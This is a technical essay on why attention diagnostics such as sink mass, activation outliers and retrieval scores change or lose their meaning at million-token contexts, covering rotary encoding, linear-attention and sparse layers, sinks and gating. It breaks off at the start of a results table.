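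They then tested this explanation with STRING, a method that changes only the position numbers at inference, not the weights. It gives distant tokens smaller distances that were common in training and keeps the true distances for nearby tokens. With STRING, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than 10 points on long-context benchmarks. The models evidently still held usable information from far back in the context, and the rarely trained angles were one reason they failed to use it.

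A model trained on million-token sequences may still have had little training on attention across long distances. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models with million-token windows, describes training on sequences of 4K tokens, then 16K, 64K and finally 1M. DeepSeek packed documents from different sources into one sequence and used a mask to stop tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another. If a million-token sequence were built from 20 separate documents of 50,000 tokens each, no token could attend to another more than 50,000 tokens away. DeepSeek reports emphasizing long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, but few papers are longer than several tens of thousands of tokens. The number of token pairs trained at each distance would therefore be more informative than the length of the sequences.

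### Rounding

Rotary encoding also depends on arithmetic precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 524,288 and 1,048,576, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4,096 apart, so software that stored positions in this format would give thousands of successive tokens the same position. Well-written implementations avoid this by computing the angles in 32 bits and rounding only afterwards.

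Even so, errors remain. In *When Precision Meets Position* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues added the same offset to every position. This keeps all distances the same, so attention should not change, but in bfloat16 it did. The discrepancy grew with input length, and the first token contributed much of it. Sink mass is also measured at the first token, so a change in sink mass at long lengths could partly come from rounding.

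Interpolation makes rounding matter more. With s = 256, moving to the next token turns the fastest pair by 1/256 of a radian, and bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are also 1/256 apart. A sine or cosine in that range may therefore round to the same number for adjacent tokens. DeepSeek applies rotary encoding to only the last 64 entries of each query and key. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the stored copies keep those 64 entries in bfloat16 and the rest in a less precise 8-bit format.

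### Removing position encoding

A model with no position encoding has no position angles to stretch or round. Its attention score is the dot product of the query and the key, with no term for distance, so a match a million tokens back scores as high as the same match one token back. The causal mask still provides some information about order, because each token attends to a different number of earlier tokens.

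The drawback of removing position encodings is that irrelevant tokens, like relevant ones, lose no attention score with distance, so they dilute the attention given to relevant tokens in full. Wang, Ji and colleagues found in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) that models without position encodings worked on longer inputs than models with common encodings, but still failed eventually as their attention spread out. Adjusting the softmax temperature of each head extended their range, which fits dilution better than unfamiliar positions as an explanation for the failure.

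Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier model, as far as he knows, to do this. Other models keep rotary encoding in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and drop it in layers that attend to the whole context. K3 can omit it everywhere because most of its layers are designed to process tokens in order. No setting changes as the input grows, so a measurement of K3's released weights at 4,096 tokens describes the same function that runs at a million.

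### Layers with a fixed-size state

K3 has 93 layers, and 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention. A softmax layer stores a key and a value for every token, and this store, called the key–value cache, grows with the input. A KDA head instead stores everything in one matrix S of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer, describes the update: the layer looks up the value that the state currently returns for the new token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference. With keys of length one, this is

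$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

where β_t, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the write, and $a_t$ contains one decay factor for each row of the state. An older layer type, Gated DeltaNet, uses one decay factor for a whole head. In AliceAI's experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores in mathematics by 2 to 6 points, though these comparisons don't isolate long-range recall.

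The state's fixed size limits recall. A state with 128 rows can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, and lookups interfere when there are more. Decay also limits recall. A row that keeps 99.9 percent of its content per token loses half of it in about 700 tokens. To keep half for a million tokens, it can lose no more than 0.00007 percent per token on average.

Later writes also erase earlier ones, even without decay. If the later keys point in random directions, each full-strength write removes on average 1/128 of what a stored key returns. After n writes, (1 − 1/128)^n remains, which is half after 88 writes and 0.04 percent after 1,000. To preserve a fact over a million tokens, a head must write very weakly most of the time or give later tokens keys nearly orthogonal to the stored one. The model can learn to do both in training, but text that resembles the fact tends to produce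 similar keys and so overwrites it.

In a softmax layer, dilution lowers a fact's share of attention, but the fact stays in the cache, and a later query that matches it more closely can still recover it. A linear layer cannot recover a fact once its state has overwritten it. This loss depends on how much the layer has written since the fact appeared, so for linear layers, distance in tokens predicts recall better than relative depth.

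K3 sets a lower bound on the decay, which third-party notes on the Kimi K3 technical report give as a log-decay of −5 per token. A row can therefore lose at most 99.3 percent of its content in one step. The computation divides by the accumulated decay over blocks of 16 tokens, and the bound keeps the result within bfloat16's range. The blocks stay at 16 tokens at any context length, so the risk of overflow from this division doesn't grow with the input. The bound doesn't limit how long a row can keep its content.

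Rizwan and colleagues used the same layer pattern in their small hybrid models, but the update they write down for the linear layers omits the correction term. Each token adds its key and value to the decaying state without first subtracting what the state already held for that key. Their hybrid results are therefore better evidence about linear attention with decay than about KDA itself.

The other 24 layers of K3 use softmax attention over the entire input. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists them as layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus layer 93. They use multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into a shorter vector but still keeps one entry per token. They also have an output gate of the kind that reduced attention sinks in Qiu and colleagues' models. At a million tokens, these layers are still subject to the full dilution of a softmax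 over a million entries, and only they can look up an individual distant token.

Some hybrids instead use sliding windows to reduce computation in some layers. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Nawrot and colleagues left Gemma 3 out of their tests at 128K tokens because its performance was near zero at that length. Google also stretched the rotary encoding of the remaining layers from a training length of 32K, so the layer pattern may not be the cause of the poor performance.

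### Layers that select or compress tokens

DeepSeek V4 keeps softmax attention but limits how many entries it covers. It alternates between two kinds of layer, and both also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

Compressed sparse attention produces one entry for every four tokens, each a weighted average over eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates all earlier entries for each query, and the softmax includes only the highest-scoring 512 in V4-Flash or 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of these entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 layers of compressed sparse attention, 20 of heavily compressed attention, and two that read only the recent window.

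Moonshot moved in the same direction with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Raschka reports that it keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with ones in which an indexer picks up to 2,048 token positions per query. Here is how many entries the softmax of the last query contains in each design:

| Context length | Kimi K3, softmax layers | Kimi K3.1 Pro, selecting layers | V4-Flash, selecting layers | V4-Flash, heavily compressed layers |
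|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 640 | 160 |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 2,048 | 640 | 1,152 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 | 640 | 8,320 |

A selecting layer reads every entry until the input exceeds its limit, which is about 2,048 tokens for K3.1 Pro and V4-Flash and 4,096 for V4-Pro. A diagnostic run on V4-Pro at 4,096 tokens therefore doesn't test selection, which removes 99.6 percent of the compressed entries at a million tokens. A curve fitted to inputs within the limit gives no information about what happens beyond it.

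Once the context contains more entries than a selecting layer can select, dilution in that layer's softmax stops growing. The indexer must then rank the evidence among the top 512 entries, out of about 262,000 at a million tokens. If the competing scores are random, the evidence needs a much smaller margin to rank that high than to get a large share of a full softmax. But entries from passages that resemble the evidence can fill all 512 places. The evidence then gets zero attention in that layer, whereas full attention would have given it a small share.

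Attention is still diluted in the heavily compressed layers. From 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens, the number of entries grows 52-fold, so an entry's score margin must rise by about 4 to keep its share of attention, compared with 5.5 under full attention. DeepSeek normalises the queries and entries just before the dot product, which confines the scores to a fixed range, as the dispersion theorems assume. However, the range is too wide for this limit to matter much. With ordinary scaling and no learned adjustment, two scores in a 512-dimensional head can differ by up to 45, while an entry needs a margin of 13.9 to receive half the attention at a million tokens.

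Nawrot and colleagues tested how much selection a model tolerates by applying six sparse methods to finished models without retraining. They used inputs of 16K to 128K tokens and cut the computed comparisons to as little as one twentieth. Models tolerated larger cuts on longer inputs, but the researchers still conclude that keeping a fixed number of entries is a poor choice and that the number should depend on length. At a million tokens, V4-Flash keeps one compressed entry in 512, which is far outside the range they tested. However, DeepSeek trained its models with selection from the 64K stage onwards, which should help.

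V4's indexer ranks only earlier entries, separately for each query, so appending text leaves earlier hidden states unchanged, unlike in schemes that compare scores over the whole input. But designs change quickly. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had described a successor with 40 layers split into an encoder and a decoder. All but two of the layers use a new version of compressed sparse attention. A map of which heads retrieve facts in V4-Flash would have no obvious counterpart in the successor.

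### Diagnostics that lose their meaning

A KDA layer has no set of attention shares that adds up to one, so sink mass, entropy and retrieval scores are undefined there. Average sink mass over softmax layers therefore covers only 24 of K3's 93 layers, and it depends on which layers remain. For example, if 24 layers of a 93-layer softmax model have a sink mass of 0.40 and the other 69 have 0.05, the average is 0.14. Replacing those 69 with linear layers raises the reported average to 0.40, even if no remaining head changes. Reporting sink mass for each layer avoids this problem.

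Each attention head in DeepSeek V4 has a learned sink logit z′, which adds exp(z′) to the softmax denominator without belonging to any token. Attention shares can therefore add up to much less than one, and a head that finds no match doesn't need to put its attention on the first token. A first-token sink mass near zero could mean either that heads had stopped discarding attention or that they had moved it to the constant exp(z′). The share that goes to the constant is the better measure, but it also depends on context length. If it is 50 percent in a heavily compressed layer at 4,096 tokens and typical scores stay the same, it falls to about 2 percent at a million, because 8,320 entries compete with it instead of 160. It would hardly change in a selecting layer that already has more entries than its selection limit.

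Here is what happens to each diagnostic in the two designs:

| Diagnostic | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | Exists in 24 of 93 layers | The first token shares its compressed entries with others, and the sink logit can replace it |
| Attention entropy | Exists in 24 of 93 layers | Needs the sink logit as an extra outcome; its maximum depends on the kind of layer |
| Retrieval score | Misses copying through linear layers | Beyond the last 128 tokens, a head attends to blocks and not to single tokens |
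| Largest activation | Learned weights over earlier outputs replace the plain running sum | The residual stream consists of four parallel vectors |
| Recall by position | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Recall by position is the only measurement that doesn't need a new definition, because it uses only the model's answers. But it can't show whether a linear state overwrote a missed fact or an indexer failed to select it.

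### Internal measurements in the 2026 reports

The technical reports on these models contain little that could replace the missing diagnostics. Rizwan and colleagues noted that the K3 report includes none of them. *DeepSeek-V4* gives internal figures at a million tokens, but only for computation and memory use. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the key–value cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

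The figure closest to a diagnostic measures how lower precision affects the indexer's selections. When DeepSeek reduced the indexer's scores from 32 bits to bfloat16, the indexer still selected 99.7 percent of the same entries, a loss of one or two out of 512 for V4-Flash. DeepSeek doesn't give the context length for this test. The test also compares only two versions of the same indexer, so it doesn't show how often either one selects the entries that full attention would have weighted most.

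Outside measurements of the indexer have the same gap. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* counts the positions V4-Flash's indexer scans while the model generates answers, and notes that these are candidates, not the entries that attention then reads.

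## Activation outliers

Activation outliers are the easiest of the diagnostics to predict at a million tokens. The largest one is usually on the first token, which later tokens can't affect because of the causal mask. Outliers on later tokens are harder to predict because they depend on the text's content and on how much text precedes them.

### What researchers have measured

Sun and colleagues first showed outliers on short sentences, then located them by running models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. To test whether the models need the outliers, they set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. In Llama-2-7B this changed only four activations out of millions, but average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. They saw no effect when they zeroed the same number of ordinary activations, or when they replaced the outliers with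 their averages over the 100 sequences. They concluded that an outlier is a constant that the model relies on and that carries almost no information about the text.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ in how much they depend on outliers, using contexts of at most 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the outliers raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.1 to about 9,000 on Wikipedia text, but raised Gemma-3-12B's only from 5.49 to 5.52. OLMo-2-1124-7B had no outliers. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on their outliers, so anyone who tracks outliers at long contexts has to test separately whether the model depends on them.

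### How an outlier forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives the most detailed account. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself all of its attention in every head, and each head's output is the token's own value vector. Summed over the heads, the attention output is the token's normalised hidden state multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. This matrix turns almost any token toward one direction, s, that triggers an outlier.

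In a test of seven Llama and Qwen models, 98.4 to 99.9 percent of vocabulary tokens produced an outlier when they came first in the text, but they rarely did so later. Most of the tokens that produced no outlier when they came first were rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training.

An early feed-forward network then amplifies the token; in Llama-2-7B it is the one in layer 2. The network multiplies two linear projections of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In the few outlier channels, the output for channel k is approximately

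$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised hidden state and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that the weights determine. If the component of $\tilde h$ along s doubles, the outlier becomes four times as large. The outlier channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they all spike together and in fixed proportions.

The residual stream carries the outlier through the middle layers, which add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. Near the end of the model (layer 31 of 32 in Llama-2-7B), another feed-forward network cancels the outlier by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

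Periods and newlines later in the text can become activation outliers in the same way as the first token. In many early-layer heads, they attend mostly to themselves regardless of what precedes them, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

Mao and colleagues dispute part of the amplification step. The formula assumes that SiLU, the nonlinear function on one of the two projections, leaves its input almost unchanged. They checked six models and found this approximately true only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the one input channel that they say controls the outlier had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other channel stayed below 2. When they fed the network random vectors, it produced outliers if the largest value was in that channel, but not if it was in either of two other channels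 they tried.

In both accounts, a single feed-forward network computes the outlier from one token's hidden state, and the outlier grows with the square of one quantity. Context length can therefore affect the outlier only through the earlier attention layers, where the first token attends to nothing but itself.

### What a longer input can change

If every input begins with the same special start token, as is usual, the first token's outlier has the same value for a given set of weights, even in a million-token run, apart from rounding. A flat curve of outlier size against context length is therefore not evidence that a model handles long contexts well. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers around 2,600 are 16 apart, so a difference of 16 between two runs may be a single rounding step.

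Rescaling the position encoding doesn't change the first token's outlier either, as long as the model's weights stay the same. Rotary encoding and YaRN's multiplier alter only the attention scores, and the first token attends only to itself, so the softmax gives it a share of 1 whatever its score. DeepSeek V4 is an exception because its softmax also includes a sink logit, which makes the first token's share depend on its score.

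Further training on long text can change the outlier, since it changes the weights. Some evidence comes from instruction fine-tuning, another kind of further training. Sun and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the outliers kept roughly the same sizes and places in most of them, but disappeared from the newline token in Mixtral-8x7B.

Appending text doesn't change the earlier hidden states, so the largest activation in the context can only stay the same or rise. Whether it can rise depends on which tokens carry outliers. Sun and colleagues sorted models into three groups, and the last column below shows what the mechanism implies for each.

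| Tokens with outliers | Models | Effect of appended text on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | Llama-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | None |
| First token and the first period or newline | Llama-2-7B | Can raise it once, at that period or newline |
| First token, delimiters and words such as "and" or "of" | Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | Can raise it at any point |

The grouping is based on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so a model in the first group could still have late outliers.

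Any rise is bounded because normalisation gives $\tilde h$ a fixed length of √d, where d is the number of channels, so the formula for $y_k$ can't exceed $\lambda_k d$ at any input length. Outliers should also become rarer at later positions. To produce an outlier, a period at position 900,000 must attend mostly to itself, which is harder when attention is spread over 900,000 other tokens. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' observation that, in 4,096-token inputs to Mixtral-8x7B, the delimiters and words with outliers were mostly in the early part. At a million tokens, the maximum therefore most likely levels off early, but this is a prediction from the mechanism.

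As the context grows, an average over tokens can make a single outlier seem to vanish, even if the maximum stays the same. For example, an outlier of 2,600 at one token adds 0.63 to an average over 4,096 tokens, but only 0.0025 to an average over 1,048,576.

The same reasoning applies to quantisation, which stores activations with fewer bits to save memory. If software uses one 8-bit scale for all tokens in a hidden state of Llama-2-7B, an outlier of 2,622 makes each step about 21 wide. Even an activation of 1.1, which is among the largest 1 percent, then rounds to zero. The first token is enough to cause this error, so it is as large in a ten-token input as in a million-token one. Using a separate scale for each token limits the error to the few tokens with outliers.

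Quantising the key cache creates a different problem, because each additional key is another chance for rounding to raise an irrelevant token's score. The rounding error of a single key need not grow with context length, since layers compute keys from normalised hidden states and the outlier's full size never reaches them. But if the errors behave like independent normal noise, the largest of them grows by about 29 percent between 4,096 and 1,048,576 tokens.

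### Removing outliers without removing sinks

Outliers and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, and normalisation connects them. Before each attention layer, the model divides the hidden state by its overall size, which the outliers dominate. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 channels, with two at 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest around 0.2, normalisation reduces the two to about 55 and 32 and the rest to about 0.004. This removes nearly all the token's own content, so every token with outliers gives the attention layer almost the same input. Their keys are then almost identical too, and a head can easily learn to attend to them by default.

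Making the outliers larger adds little to this. Doubling both still gives 55 and 32. The training experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* are consistent with this. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. The sink ratio here is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token input receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

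The same series of experiments changed the normalisation itself, in Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention or feed-forward block (the usual design) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| As above, but attention normalises its input only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
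| DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Normalising a block's output stops the block from writing a huge value into the residual stream. DynamicTanh limits each channel separately, so one large channel can't shrink the others. All three changes nearly or entirely removed the outliers, but sinks remained about as common or became more common. The models still used the first token as a default target, but through some other mechanism. The third variant's query–key normalisation comes from the Olmo family, which also includes the model without outliers in Owen and colleagues' survey.

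In a trained model, the sink can still depend on the outlier. Mao and colleagues overwrote the controlling channel on the first token of ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The outlier disappeared, and the first token's average attention share in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Part of that 0.46 is due to the sentences being short. The average includes the first token's attention to itself, so uniform attention in a ten-token sentence would give 0.29. This result is consistent with the training experiments, because a model trained without outliers can learn another way to form a sink, while a model that loses its outlier after training has no chance to adjust.

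Outlier size is an especially poor proxy for sink strength in long contexts, because the first token's share of attention can fall as attention spreads over more tokens, while its outlier stays the same size. Training length can also move the two in opposite directions. Leaving short contexts out of training raised the largest activation tenfold but lowered the sink ratio to 13 percent.

### Large values in queries and keys

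*LongAct* (Ping, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of large activation on longer inputs, the channels with the largest values in each head's queries and keys. It tested Qwen3-8B on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on texts that range from under 32K to over 128K. The model answered no questions correctly when the top 30 percent of activations were overwritten with the overall mean of the query or key values, and it answered 108 correctly when the bottom 30 percent were overwritten.

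This test can't establish that large activations are pivotal for long-context reasoning, although Ping and colleagues take it as evidence that they are. A score of 108 out of 503 is 21 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3-8B scores 33.6 percent without either change, so both changes did serious harm. In the example they print, overwriting the large activations made the model repeat the digit 3 endlessly, which would presumably ruin its answers to short questions too. Ping and colleagues report neither a short-context control nor a breakdown of this test by length.

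The effect of replacing outliers also depends on the replacement value. Sun and colleagues found that setting outliers to zero severely damaged the model, but setting them to their own averages did no harm. Ping and colleagues used one mean for all channels, which is closer to zeroing. Using each channel's own mean instead would show whether the large channels carry information about the text or only a constant.

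Their training results are better evidence that these channels matter. In one reinforcement learning run, the only query and key weights updated were those behind the largest 30 percent of channels, while all the model's other types of weights were also updated. That model scored 36.7 percent on LongBench v2, compared with 29.8 percent when the smallest channels were chosen instead. On texts over 128K the scores were 34.7 and 26.9 percent, but the gap was about as large on texts under 32K.

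These channels also differ from the first-token outliers in that they are large across the whole input, with no consistent pattern by position. Ping and colleagues measure a channel by the square root of its summed squares over all tokens, so this measure grows with the square root of the context length T even if typical values stay the same. It would rise 16-fold between 4,096 and 1,048,576 tokens. The ranking of channels within a head can still be compared across lengths, but the raw magnitudes have to be divided by √T first.

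## Attention sinks

The first token's outlier stays the same size as the input grows, but dilution lowers the token's share of attention. A sink that dominates a head at 4,096 tokens may therefore receive only a small share of its attention at a million. The effect of this change depends on the sink's function in the head.

### How the first token attracts attention

Normalisation makes the first token's key nearly constant across prompts, so a head can learn to align its queries with that key and give the first token a high score whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that sink keys usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions.

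The direction of the first token's key matters more to the attention sink than its length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and for the first token the cosine was large enough to outweigh the key's short length.

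A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink key from ordinary keys. When *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reduced the head dimension of its 7-billion-parameter models from 128 to 8, the sink ratio (the share of heads with a strong sink) fell from 46.0 to 4.1 percent.

The first-token sink depends little on what the token means. Gu and colleagues found it in 99 percent of LLaMA3-8B's heads on natural text, in 91 percent on random tokens, and in none when the input repeated a single token. In the repeated input, every copy has the same hidden state and the same outliers, so the first one doesn't stand out.

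### How a head does almost nothing

A sink lets a head contribute very little to the residual stream. If the first token receives a share a of the attention, the head's output is

$$o_t = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,\bar v_t$$

where $v_1$ is the first token's value and $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value is unusually small. With a at 0.95 and $v_1$ close to zero, the output is only a twentieth of what it would be without the first token.

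*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models of about 60 million parameters with an extra learned key in each head, paired with a value of zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 percent of heads, the first token stopped being one, and the loss hardly changed. When they paired the extra key with a large fixed value instead, the sink moved back to the first token. Heads evidently learn to attend to a target that adds little to their output.

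The softmax makes such a target useful because attention shares must add up to one. Sigmoid attention scores each token separately, without this constraint. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention lowered the proportion of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. The sinks returned when Gu and colleagues normalised the sigmoid scores in a smaller model so that they added up to one.

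Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads also protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer blends other tokens' information into a token's hidden state, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to distinguish. They expect larger models to need more idle heads, and the Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. In the 8B model, 46 percent of heads give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention, compared with 73 percent in the 70B and 78 percent in the 405B.

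Their more direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B and found that the change spread further through the other hidden states when they removed the start token. But in their own 120-million-parameter models, removing a start token that had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token in the same way, removing it impairs the model generally, and the wider spread could come from that impairment as well as from the missing sink.

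### Idle heads in longer contexts

A head stays idle only while the sink receives nearly all of the head's attention. Suppose a head gives the first token 99 percent of its attention at 4,096 tokens, and all other tokens have equal scores. If the scores stay the same as the context grows, the first token's share falls to 76 percent at 131,072 tokens and 28 percent at 1,048,576. The other tokens then receive 72 percent of the attention instead of 1 percent, so the head is no longer idle.

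The result depends heavily on how strong the sink was at the shorter length. A head that gives the first token 80 percent of its attention at 4,096 tokens gives it less than 2 percent at a million, while a head that starts at 99.9 percent still gives it 80 percent. Heads that look almost equally idle in a short test can behave very differently at a million tokens.

Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that switching heads like Gemma's must eventually lose their sharpness as the context grows. This may do less harm than one would expect from the percentages. A head that spreads its attention over a million tokens averages their values, and most of the differences between them cancel, so it would probably add something close to a constant to each hidden state. This could still do harm, because the model learned to work without that constant and many heads could start to add one at around the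 same length.

Training on longer text can also increase the margin a head gives the sink. The calculation therefore predicts the sink's behavior on longer inputs only if the weights stay fixed, without further training.

### Four million tokens through a short cache

Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on sinks while trying to run them on endless text. To save memory, they first cached only the keys and values of recent tokens. The models began to produce nonsense as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the cache, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

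Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so if the first token holds 90 percent of the attention, removing it multiplies every other token's share by ten. A head that had contributed almost nothing then adds a large update to the residual stream, and this happens in many heads at once.

StreamingLLM prevents this by always keeping the first four tokens. In MIT HAN Lab's sample code, the cache holds 1,020 entries, so a query at the end of a four-million-token stream attends to about one in 4,000 of the tokens the model has read.

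Dilution stops increasing once this cache is full, because the softmax then always covers the same number of tokens. The stable perplexity therefore shows only that a sink keeps working in a softmax over about a thousand entries, however many times that softmax is repeated. A query can't attend directly to a fact from 2,000 tokens earlier, because the cache no longer contains it.

The number of tokens to keep in the cache depends on training. MIT HAN Lab describes two models of 160 million parameters, one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. That model needed to keep only the sink token, while the ordinary model needed to keep four tokens.

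OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace the sink token with a learned constant in each head's softmax denominator, similar to DeepSeek V4's sink logit. The constant is the same for every query, so it can't increase with input length. A sink token's score, however, depends on the query, so the model has some room to learn to raise it for longer inputs.

### Training length

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about how training length affects sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied the sequence length. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the sequences got longer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained models of 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied which positions in a sequence counted towards the loss:

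| Positions included in the loss | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Sinks became rare only when the loss excluded early positions. Barbero and colleagues always included those positions, so their results don't conflict with the last four rows. Having fewer scored positions can't explain the drop, because the range from 2,048 to 6,144 contains about as many positions as the range from 1 to 4,096.

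The two studies differ on the effect of the maximum length, possibly because their models received different amounts of training. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks developed faster with longer sequences until they levelled off. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after enough optimisation, between 1,000 and 2,000 steps in their standard set-up, and disappear when the training data is too limited. Training of the small models on short sequences may have stopped before sinks formed, while the 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 20 times as many tokens. Training a small model on 128-token sequences for much longer would test this.

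The 1.2 percent figure also needs care because the test inputs may have been only 64 tokens long. The appendix of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives that length for the sink ratio, but it also describes splitting the evaluation text into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens. If the inputs were 64 tokens long, the ratio covers only queries at positions where the model's predictions never counted towards the loss. Queries after position 2,048 could still have a strong sink. Measuring the ratio on those later queries would show whether the sink disappeared or only moved to positions where predictions counted towards the loss.

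The paper concludes that sinks mainly support short-range prediction, because they let a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful. Barbero and colleagues consider sinks necessary for learning from long contexts. Both views are compatible with heads needing a way to stay inactive, but the experiments don't establish whether a model needs this more often at long range.

The effect of million-token training on attention sinks is uncertain. Ordinary training includes every position in the loss, but only 0.4 percent of the positions in a million-token sequence have 4,096 or fewer tokens of context. A long final stage on such sequences could therefore resemble the experiments that left early positions out of the loss. Earlier stages on shorter sequences would reduce this resemblance, as would packing short documents together and preventing attention between them.

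### Replacing the sink with a gate

Qiu and colleagues' gate gives heads a more direct way to be idle, because it can shrink a head's output to almost nothing wherever the attention goes. It computes its factors from the current token's hidden state $x_t$:

$$o'_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W x_t) \odot o_t$$

Here W is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and lowered the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed. A gate shared by all heads left the first token with 30.1 percent of attention, and a gate that didn't depend on the input left it with 36.4 percent.

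*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found much the same in separately trained models. A gate for each channel lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.5 percent, a gate for each head lowered it to 6.4 percent, and a single gate shared by all heads lowered it only to 31.2 percent. Gates that used only a token's position, or no input, left it above 41 percent. A gate therefore replaces the sink only if it can close individual heads in response to the text.

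In theory, a gate should hold up better than a sink on long inputs. Its value is computed from one token's hidden state rather than a sum over the context, so adding tokens can't dilute it. It could still fail if hidden states late in a long input differ from those in training.

Long-context scores are consistent with this advantage. On RULER at 128K tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7, according to figures Rizwan and colleagues take from Qiu and colleagues. However, the gate changes what a model can compute as well as where it attends, and the first token's share of attention at 128K is unknown, so the 27-point difference can't all be attributed to a missing sink.

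### The SinkProbe pilot

In their SinkProbe pilot, Rizwan and colleagues compare four models of about one million parameters each. The first has eight ordinary softmax layers, and the second adds a gate to each layer. The third is a hybrid with three linear layers for every gated softmax layer. The fourth adds attention residuals to this hybrid, which replace the running sum of layer outputs with a learned weighted average. Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals.

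They trained each model with three random seeds, for 1,500 steps each, on 96-token sequences. Each sequence contains four key-value pairs among filler, and the model must give the value for one of the keys at the end. Guessing at random among all 12 possible values would score 8.3 percent, and guessing among the four values in the context would score 25 percent, so only a score above 25 percent is evidence of retrieval.

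Here are the averages over the three seeds at the shortest and longest lengths:

| Model | Sink mass, 96 / 768 tokens | Largest activation, 96 / 768 | Recall, 96 / 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
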